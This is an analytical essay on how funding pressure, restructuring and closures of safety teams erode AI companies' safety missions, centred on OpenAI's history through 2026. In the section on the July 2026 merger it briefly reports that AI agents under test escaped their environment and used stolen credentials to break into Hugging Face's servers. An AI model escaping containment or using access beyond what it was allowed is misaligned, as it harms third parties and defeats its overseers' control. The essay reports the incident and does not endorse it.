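Even if the magazine result applied in full, a founder's exit would probably not destroy a large AI firm. For a company with the yearly hazard of 0.05 used earlier, the chance of surviving the next five years would fall from 78% to 65%. The studies don't provide a similar figure for the safety commitment. They do suggest that a departure planned by investors who want faster growth would be a worse sign for a safety mission than a founder's sudden death or illness, because the investors would choose a successor to pursue that growth. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so investors would find it hard to force them out, but nobody else could easily stop the founders from changing the mission.

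## How the need for money changes a mission

Founders who hold most of the votes can still run out of money, and whoever supplies more may want something in return. Mission drift, in which another purpose gradually replaces an organization's stated one, often starts this way.

When a mission costs more than its supporters will donate, the organization turns to lenders, investors or large customers. These outsiders gain influence even without votes, because the organization will probably need their money again. They ask about things they can count, such as revenue or the share of loans repaid, and managers who report to them every quarter spend less time on goals that nobody can measure. Eventually the organization hires and promotes people for producing countable results, so the outsiders have little need to press for them.

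Promotion alone can fill a firm's top jobs with people who put revenue first, even if no one is fired for caring about the mission. Suppose that half of a firm's junior staff put the mission first and half put revenue first, and that the second group is 1.5 times as likely to win each promotion. Five levels up, the odds that a manager puts revenue first are 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, so only 12% of top managers put the mission first.

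At any point, an organization can stop its need for money from changing its mission, for example by finding a patient donor. The evidence on how often this happens is better in other fields than in AI.

### Communes, small lenders and hospitals

Israeli kibbutzim were socialist communes, and hiring outsiders for wages contradicted their founding ideas. In *Organization and ideology* (1997), Simons and Ingram measured how much hired labor kibbutzim used between 1951 and 1965. Economic incentives and dependence on outside resources, particularly from banks, led them to use more. Size, age and industrialization also affected how much they used. According to GEO's *Degeneration and Regeneration in Worker Cooperatives* (2019), a summary for people who run cooperatives, the kibbutzim that relied most on bank loans took on outside workers fastest, and those with a strong shared ideology were much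 less likely to hire them.

Like the research on Japanese job guarantees, the study followed a commitment inside organizations that survived. The banks' part in the change is harder to judge. GEO presumes that lenders used the debts as leverage, but an expanding kibbutz would have needed both loans and more workers even if its bank had applied no pressure. The finding on ideology has more support, since Zachary Sheaffer, Benson Honig and Abraham Carmeli found a similar protective effect in data on 171 kibbutzim from 1990 to 1997. Beliefs can also follow practice. When kibbutzim replaced equal sharing with market wages around 2000, their members began to vote less for the left.

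Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later took commercial money, and critics expected them to abandon the poorest borrowers, since a tiny loan costs nearly as much to administer as a large one. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) compared 346 lenders with almost 18 million borrowers. Many lenders treat lending to women as a sign that they are reaching the poor, and women made up about 85% of borrowers at the typical nonprofit but about half at the typical bank. Banks also made much larger loans relative to local incomes. But the study compared different lenders at one point in time, and the banks may have served better-off customers from the beginning.

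Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, followed several hundred lenders over 11 years and found little drift. The industry's average loan had not grown, and lenders had not moved toward city customers or away from group lending. But lenders that earned more per customer tended to make larger loans, so the pressure critics described was probably real. Lower costs seem to have offset it, because a lender that can process small loans cheaply has less reason to give up small borrowers.

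The Mexican lender Compartamos shows why people can disagree about whether a firm has drifted from its mission. It began as a charity in 1990 and listed its shares in 2007, when it was charging poor borrowers more than 80% a year in interest. Its early backers made fortunes. But it had also grown from about 60,000 customers to more than 600,000 in the six years before the listing, and donations could hardly have paid for that growth.

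Hospitals provide a cleaner test because some change legal form on a known date. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others. Death rates, quality of care and the share of poor patients changed by about the same amount in both groups. But an earlier study, *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan, 2002), found that mortality rose in the first two years after a conversion, while staffing fell and profits rose, though most of the harm then faded.

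The effect of a health insurer becoming for-profit depends on its market power. Leemore Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied nonprofit health plans that became for-profit in 11 states. Premiums rose where the converting plan had a large market share, and its rivals raised theirs too.

The reassuring hospital result may not carry over to AI. Governments and insurers track hospital deaths, but nobody can measure how many disasters a careful AI developer avoided. American nonprofit hospitals also earned most of their income from selling services long before they converted. Much of their drift may have happened by then, in which case the legal change itself would have had little effect.

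### Why a board might drift when its shareholders care

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes how a company can drift from its mission even if its owners aren't greedy. The two economists assume that most shareholders care somewhat about harm to others, but only when they feel responsible for it.

Their example has a company that can earn $100 and do no damage, or earn $150 and cause $60 worth of pollution. A shareholder who puts weight λ on the damage, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean choice if

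λ > (150 − 100) / 60

or about 0.83. Suppose that most shareholders are above this threshold and the board plans to stay clean, so the shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money now offers $120 for the whole company, and says that anyone who refuses will be bought out at a rate of $105 once the bid succeeds. (The two offer prices are invented.) Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result. If the bid fails, those who tendered have still sold at $120 and can buy back in at $100. If it succeeds, they have $120 and not $105. So they all sell, including the ones who would have voted against pollution, and the bidder makes $30.

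A board that expects this can keep its job only by polluting first. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift. Companies drift only from clean to dirty, because a buyer who paid $150 for the dirty company and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100.

AI strengthens the contrast between voting and selling. If the extra profit were $50 and the expected damage were $6,000, a shareholder would vote for caution even if they gave the damage only 1% as much weight as their profit. When the same shareholder decides whether to sell to a bidder, the damage doesn't affect the decision, however large it is.

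Hart and Zingales doubted that takeovers still worked this way in the United States. Courts had made such two-price offers very difficult, and companies' defenses against hostile bids now force something like a vote. They thought drift could continue anyway because many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value. Benefit corporations are meant to correct that belief, but Hart and Zingales wondered whether founders could write missions that were clear, flexible and enforceable all at once.

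They also questioned the common view that competition drives out good behavior. When competition has reduced the profit from the dirty choice, shareholders give up less by refusing it. However, if the price doesn't cover a clean firm's costs, refusing means closing down. With only two firms, the dirty rival may take the whole market, and shareholders have to decide whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway.

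### Employees and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, argues that AI firms have guarded against investors when employees and cloud suppliers are the greater threat. OpenAI and Anthropic limited investors' power over their boards, but gave these "superstakeholders", as the article calls them, large stakes in future profits. While an ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, a research team or a cloud provider can stop the company from working.

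Start-ups pay in shares because they don't have enough cash, and those shares can become very valuable. In February 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If an employee has a salary of $500,000 and shares worth $5 million (again invented figures), a delayed release that lowers the share price by 10% costs them $500,000, a year's salary. Most workers have reason to dislike risky strategies, since they lose their jobs if the company fails. AI researchers can easily find another job, so little offsets the attraction of a higher share price.

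Microsoft was also both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier of its computing power. Much of its investment reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits, and Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers. On the article's admittedly speculative reading, this double role defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023.

The article suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. But such goals are hard to measure, and shares that vest in three years won't restrain someone whose work becomes dangerous in ten. Another idea is to raise money through debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. A firm could then pay its staff in cash, if it found enough lenders who cared about the mission.

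### OpenAI's legal form from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. But it received only about $130 million in donations in total, and by 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity, saying it had to pay for large-scale computing and compete for talented staff. The nonprofit kept control, and the subsidiary's partnership agreement gave the nonprofit's mission priority over profit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors would not benefit from licenses to artificial general intelligence, and only a minority of directors could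 hold a financial stake. But most employees moved to the subsidiary and received equity in it, so a board that was supposed to be indifferent to growth now oversaw employees with a financial interest in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

The profit cap became a problem once OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars. Investors in its October 2024 round could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its 2025 investment by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its first plan would have left the nonprofit with shares but without control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

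The recapitalization took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation in which the OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also required that a safety committee of the Foundation be able to halt the release of a model, that the committee's chair not sit on the company's board, and that OpenAI warn them before major changes to its governance. These conditions added to the rule that directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety.

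In return, investors got rid of the cap. A simplified calculation shows what the Foundation exchanged. Let V be the total value that OpenAI ever pays out and C the most that all capped investors together could have received. Under the old terms the nonprofit's share was V − C if V was larger than C, and otherwise nothing. Now it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

V = C / 0.74

or about 1.35 times C. If C were $1 trillion and OpenAI turned out to be worth $500 billion, the Foundation would have gone from nothing to $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $3 trillion, it would have gone from $2 trillion to $780 billion. (It also received the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which narrows the gap.) The Foundation therefore does better if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and worse in the extraordinary case for which the cap was designed.

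### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. If he had won, the court could have made OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit dismantled. OpenAI's side argued that his donations had no conditions attached.

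On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jury had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

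The dispute over whether Musk sued OpenAI in time shows why courts are a poor remedy for mission drift. Musk had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, he argued that the breach wasn't complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. A donor who sues at the first small step may have little harm to show, but waiting until the change is unmistakable may mean missing the deadline. State attorneys general are better placed because they can bargain before a change takes effect, as they did in 2025.

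OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing three weeks after the verdict, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its latest valuation was $852 billion. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* described the listing as a way to raise more cash as the AI race quickened. The filing removed none of the safeguards from 2025, but a listing would give OpenAI a share price that employees and directors could check every day.

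*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 Interconnects essay, predicted something like this. It argued that a laboratory could raise around $100 billion only by looking normal to traditional investors or by belonging to a company that already had the money. OpenAI's path fits that argument well. The essay also expressed doubt that Anthropic could thrive as an independent company, and Anthropic's listing in November 2026 counts against that doubt.

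### Which pressure moved OpenAI

Neither account of amoral drift explains OpenAI's first change of structure, in 2019, when it needed computers and engineers that donations couldn't pay for. It had no shareholders who could sell to a bidder, and its staff had no equity to protect until the new structure gave them shares. Those shares may explain why going back became so hard.

In February 2025 a group led by Musk made a hostile bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI, and the board unanimously rejected it. Hart and Zingales's mechanism couldn't operate here because no group of small shareholders could sell control without the directors' consent. A public listing probably won't change this as long as the Foundation appoints the company's directors. Hart and Zingales's other explanation, that directors mistake profit for a legal duty, doesn't fit either, because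 the nonprofit's directors knew their duty was to the mission.

The Harvard argument is stronger on what followed, and the suppliers' role has grown since it appeared. The recapitalization left Microsoft with a 27% stake in OpenAI and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, including $50 billion committed by Amazon, which rents computing power to OpenAI, and $30 billion by Nvidia, which makes the chips. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to paralyze OpenAI, but they all profit when it expands.

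But the article underrates the threat ordinary investors pose to the mission, which it calls "virtually nonexistent". The deadlines that forced OpenAI's 2025 restructuring came largely from investors like SoftBank, which wanted normal shares. The article also treats employees as more uniform than they are. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's case to let them argue against any loss of nonprofit control. Anthropic pays its staff in shares and depends on Amazon and Google for computing, but it still refused the Pentagon's terms.

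The kibbutz study fits OpenAI's history better than either theory because it found that the organizations most in need of outside money changed fastest. This explanation doesn't require bad faith. OpenAI maintains that its mission is too expensive to succeed without investors, and that changing its legal form therefore served the mission. The growth of Compartamos shows that such an argument can be partly true. A firm's choices when its financial interests conflict with safety show whether its mission has drifted or only its means have changed.

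OpenAI's postponed listing looks like such a case. In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that going public would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety", and ruled out a listing that year (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). But OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait. Three months earlier, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that Altman might hold out for a higher valuation. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, and had cut its latest private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Altman's concern may well have been sincere, but a company loses little by postponing a sale when demand is weak. Turning away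 eager investors would have been better evidence of the mission's strength.

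## How long safety teams last

A company can close the team that works on its mission without changing the mission's wording. Closing a team takes no shareholder vote and usually no regulator's consent, and the staff can often move to other jobs in the company. This is probably the easiest way to give up a safety commitment. Outsiders also find a closure hard to judge, because the work may continue under another name.

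### Why some jobs outlast others

Organizational ecologists mostly count whole organizations, but a few researchers have treated the jobs inside one organization as a population with births and deaths. The management scholar Anne Miner set out the idea in *Structural Evolution Through Idiosyncratic Jobs* (1990) and published an ecological study of formal jobs in 1991. Most jobs exist on paper before anyone fills them, but Miner focused on idiosyncratic jobs, which managers create around a particular person. These jobs introduce activities that top management never planned. Layoffs, reorganizations and budget changes then remove some of them, while formal job descriptions preserve others. Miner warned that the surviving jobs need not be the useful ones, because survival depends on the criteria managers apply when they cut jobs.

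OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in 2024 and put the researcher Joshua Achiam in charge. When it closed the team in early 2026, it gave Achiam a new title, "chief futurist". About five months later, Achiam announced a departure from the company. A job created for one person outlasts that person only if somebody writes down what it involves and hires a successor.

Hasan, Ferguson and Koning (2015), in *The Lives and Deaths of Jobs*, studied the ties between jobs using 25 years of personnel records and job descriptions for the nonacademic staff of one of America's largest public universities. Jobs in technically interdependent clusters, where each relies on the others' work, were less likely to disappear. If an accountant and two laboratory managers can't close the month's accounts without one clerk's figures, all three will object when somebody proposes to cut the clerk. But a job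 in a cluster was more vulnerable if its neighbors disappeared, and the ties gave no protection when the university changed strategy or restructured.

The main result fits the cascade model described earlier, in which a unit is hard to remove once others have organized their work around it. The exception may matter more for AI firms, because they reorganize often and safety teams tend to close during reorganizations. Ties between jobs also take time to form, and a safety team may not have enough time in a firm that doubles its staff every year.

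### Dependence and independence

A firm can tie its safety team to product work by putting the team's members among the engineers. The team and the product managers then depend on each other. A team member whose manager set the launch date, and whose bonus depends on meeting it, will find it harder to say that the model shouldn't ship. A separate team with its own budget can object more freely, but the product managers lose little if it closes.

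An invented example shows what is at stake in this choice. Suppose a firm would release one dangerous model a year if nobody stopped it. A separate team stops 60% of these releases but faces a yearly hazard of closure of 0.40. An embedded team stops only 20% but faces a hazard of 0.10. If the firm never replaces a closed team, the expected number of dangerous releases stopped in T years is

stopped = q × (1 − exp(−hT)) / h

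where q is the share that the team stops and h is its hazard of closure. The part after q is the average number of years that the team exists during the period. Over five years the separate team stops 1.3 releases and the embedded team 0.8, although the separate team has only a 14% chance of still existing at the end. The embedded team doesn't catch up for about 14 years.

A team's lifespan is therefore a poor measure of its value. The result also depends heavily on how far integration weakens a team's objections. If the embedded team stopped a third of the dangerous releases instead of a fifth, the two designs would be equal after five years. An embedded team might well stop a third, since people who work beside the engineers can spot problems earlier.

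### What AI ethics workers told researchers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a study of how such staff get anything done, is based on interviews with 25 people. Most were current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and gave an outside view of the teams. The sample may not be typical, since the researchers approached more than 150 people and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice.

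Product teams said they were happy to help, and hardly anyone described open hostility. But the ethics workers had no authority to require changes and no guaranteed budget, so they relied on personal influence. One worker asked around to learn whose opinion carried the most weight on a team before presenting any results. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers build a better product. A director outside the field told the researchers there had never been a need to consult the company's fairness team.

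Reorganizations particularly hurt people who worked this way. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Each reshuffle also broke up relationships that ethics workers had spent months building. They had to earn goodwill again from each new manager, whereas a formal power would have survived the change. Interdependence failed to protect jobs at the university during reorganizations, and the interviews suggest this was because a reorganization cuts the ties that made a job hard to remove.

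Ethics workers in the interviews had better experiences when they reviewed a product early in its design than just before launch, when any objection meant a delay. This favors integrating safety teams into product teams. But product managers controlled the time and money, and employees advanced by meeting launch deadlines and performance targets, so working closely with a product team gave an ethics worker access but very little power. One interviewee quit a company after realizing that stopping a bad launch might mean becoming a whistleblower with no protection.

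Much of this is now out of date. The interviewees worked mainly on fairness and similar harms, in companies where AI was one product feature among many. At a frontier developer the model is the product, and testing it for dangerous abilities is a technical specialty with its own career path. Safety frameworks now require some of the reviews that ethics workers once had to push for, and outside groups such as METR examine some models. In December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams. But reorganizations continue, and objecting still carries personal risk.

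### What became of ten teams

The table lists six teams that closed or reportedly closed, and four with no reported closure as of December 2026. Where only a team's starting year is known, its lifespan is measured from the middle of that year. AGI Readiness has no clear starting date and is counted as lasting one year.

| Team | Start | End | Years | Reason given | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
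| Microsoft Ethics and Society | 2020 or earlier | March 2023 | 2.7 | Company-wide layoffs | Office of Responsible AI, product teams |
| Meta Responsible AI | 2019 | November 2023 | 4.4 | Bringing staff closer to products | Generative AI and infrastructure teams |
| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 0.9 | Deeper integration with research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | 1.0 | Its head left | Other teams |
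| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | 1.3 | Reorganization | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| OpenAI Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026 (OpenAI denies closure) | 2.8 | Deeper integration | Subject leads under the head of safety |
| OpenAI Safety Systems | Late 2023 | Open | 3.0 | | |
| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Open | 7.4 | | |
| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | About 2016 | Open | 10.4 | | |
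| Anthropic's interpretability team | 2021 | Open | 5.4 | | |

None of the companies said it was abandoning the work. In ecological terms, these endings look more like mergers than deaths, but it is unclear how much of the original work continued inside the units that absorbed the teams.

Microsoft's two teams are useful to compare because the same company closed one and kept the other. Ethics and Society, which helped product designers put the company's principles into practice, had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, whom Microsoft laid off five months later while it was hurrying OpenAI's models into its products. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules and reviews sensitive uses, survived. A product team could launch without advice from Ethics and Society, but it had to complete the steps that the office's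 rules required. The outcome does not contradict the university study, even though the team closest to the products closed, because being close to other units is different from being necessary to them.

Meta's team had also shrunk before Meta disbanded it and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could carry out its plans, similar to what the ethics workers described.

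OpenAI started more specialist safety teams than the other firms and closed more. The head of its trust and safety division, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), the company stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with Safety Systems, which was to work on deploying models safely; Superalignment, on controlling AI more capable than people; and Preparedness, on assessing what new models could do. Only Safety Systems undisputedly still exists. It is also the one whose work OpenAI needs for every product launch, which fits the idea that a team is safer when the company depends on it.

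OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most explicit promise behind it. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment over four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave from his university to work on the team, described it as being split up and merged into other teams (Aaronson, in *Openness on OpenAI*).

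AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. It closed when its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Brundage expected to be "more impactful externally", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Mission Alignment was a small team meant to promote OpenAI's stated purpose. Altman announced its head on September 25, 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (2026) that it had closed the team and said the members had other roles (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

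Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment all closed around the time their heads resigned or took another job. Perhaps the teams existed largely because of those people, as Miner's theory would suggest. But the heads may have left because they could already see that the company had stopped backing their work.

### A crude closure rate

The ten teams existed for about 39 years in total, and six of them closed. Dividing one by the other gives

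6 / 39.3 = 0.15 closures per team-year

At that rate, about 47% of safety teams would survive five years. If OpenAI is right that Preparedness never closed, there were five closures in slightly more team-years, and the rate falls to 0.13 per team-year. Even allowing only for chance, six closures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.33, so the five-year survival rate could be between 19% and 76%.

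A larger problem is that a team is more likely to be on the list if it has closed, because closures make the news. If 100 teams start on the same day and face a yearly hazard of 0.10, 26 will have closed after three years. The 100 teams will have existed for a total of 259 team-years, and dividing 26 by 259 gives the correct rate. An observer who hears of every closure but knows about only a fifth of the survivors would count the same 26 closures against 81 team-years and get a rate of 0.32, more than three times the true one. An observer who knew only of the closed teams in the table would put the rate at 0.46.

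The bias can also make losses look smaller than they are. People outside a company may never hear that a four-person team with no public name has closed. A team can also stay open after most of its members have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year, as people were "individually giving up". A count of open teams would have missed much of that decline. Microsoft's Ethics and Society counted as one surviving team both before and after it lost three quarters of its members.

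OpenAI's rate is about 0.44 closures per team-year, or 0.32 if Preparedness survived, compared with 0.07 for the other companies together. This gap is hard to interpret. Reporters watch OpenAI more closely than any other developer, and three of the five teams from other companies are on the list because they are well-known survivors. OpenAI also named and announced groups that another firm might have listed only in a budget. Still, some of the difference is probably real, since four closures in nine team-years would be very unlikely if OpenAI's true rate were 0.07, which would give an expected number below one.

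### The merger of July 2026 and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of a research division, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo, which Maxwell Zeff reported for WIRED. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. He also wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

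OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Achiam, former safety teams leader Sandhini Agarwal and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar also left that summer (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

The merger came just before OpenAI's most serious known safety failure became public. Later in July the company disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team was responsible for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework.

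OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. On August 18 a spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) published the denial above its original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks, but the accounts differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

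Preparedness had unstable leadership for most of its life, and nobody led it long enough to see many models through it. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down within a year to become an intern on a healthcare project at OpenAI. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI after July but took a narrower assignment on the safety of AI that helps to improve itself (Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026)).

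Dividing the work by subject can also hide risks that span subjects. A model might be moderately good at both hacking and biology, alarming neither specialist, even though the combination is more dangerous than either skill alone. One person has to review the whole assessment to notice this. Jain may do that, but Jain also runs the rest of the safety organization.

### The firings and resignation of October 2026

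On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR published a detailed report in late August. Wang was a program manager.

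OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three dismissed safety team members broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three replied on October 8 with a four-page letter denying that they had leaked concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press or acted improperly in their dealings with METR. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. Wang said that OpenAI had objected to her opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access while she was recruiting and she had asked the IT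 department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

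Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true if a real breach drew a harsher response because of who committed it. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping a personnel investigation private, and a researcher can care about safety and still mishandle a document. But the company has asked the public to trust a finding it hasn't shown, about people whose work included helping an outside body check OpenAI.

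The effect on the remaining staff depends only partly on who is right. Employees who don't know which act led to a dismissal have to avoid anything that might have caused it, including ordinary conversations with an auditor. The letter warned that the dismissals were making people afraid to speak. If so, the safety organization could lose some of its ability to object even if no team is closed.

The university study also suggests why a post like Korbak's might be at risk of being cut. Interdependence protects a job when colleagues inside the organization need its output. A contact for an outside auditor serves people who have no say in the company's staffing, and the more useful the contact is to them, the more awkward the results may be for the employer. Firms could reduce this risk by writing the contact's duties and permissions into their agreements with auditors, so that both sides would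 at least know what the contact was allowed to share.

David Robinson chose to leave OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson called the company's culture broken and said that AI developers should work as carefully as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI openly defends the method Robinson criticized, which is to release a system, look for problems and improve its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

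Robinson praised former colleagues as smart and hard-working and, in the reported excerpts, didn't blame any team's position on the organization chart. The essay therefore challenges both designs. If the pace of launches is the problem, a separate team will keep losing arguments about dates, and an embedded team will work at the same pace as everyone else. Robinson's own job was closely tied to launches, so the theory would predict its survival. OpenAI can hire someone else to write the next report, but it can less easily replace the judgment of a person who, after three and a half years, was already among its longest-serving employees.

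### Whether integration strengthens safety work

OpenAI's case for integration has some merit. Greg Brockman, its president, argued that more capable models need stronger safeguards and that the changes would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together (Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*). The ethics workers' experience supports part of this, since their advice had the most effect early in a project. Two weeks after Superalignment's leaders quit in 2024, several independent safety researchers told Aaron Holmes of The Information that isolating the team might have been a mistake, because it could set safety staff and other researchers against each other. Warnings can also pile up unread in a central team.

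There are also signs that OpenAI can still pause or slow its own work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a long-running model internally saw it fail in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company considers critical. Neither episode is much evidence of the merger's effects. The first pause may have happened before the merger, and the August decision came so soon after it that the company probably relied on tests and thresholds developed under the old structure.

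The reporting line is the weakest point in the case. If one vice president is responsible for both safety and research, that person can settle a serious disagreement between them without anyone above hearing of it. With separate bosses, the disagreement would go up to the chief executive, and perhaps to the board. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but only if somebody brings it a problem. A merged organization could avoid this by letting safety staff take objections straight to the committee.

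OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024, when it said it was integrating Superalignment's work more deeply into research. It has since had more than two years to show results. Supporters could say the models changed so much that the first integration had to be redone, but the company has not published a comparison of its safety work before and after either change.

Such a comparison would require knowing, for each major model, when safety staff first got access, how long they had, how often they asked for a delay or a change, and how often managers refused. Integration should give safety staff earlier access and lead to more changes during development and fewer emergencies just before launch. A fall in the number of objections would be ambiguous, because engineers could be fixing problems sooner or people could have stopped raising them. Refusals are more informative, especially if the record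 includes who made the decision and what happened after release.

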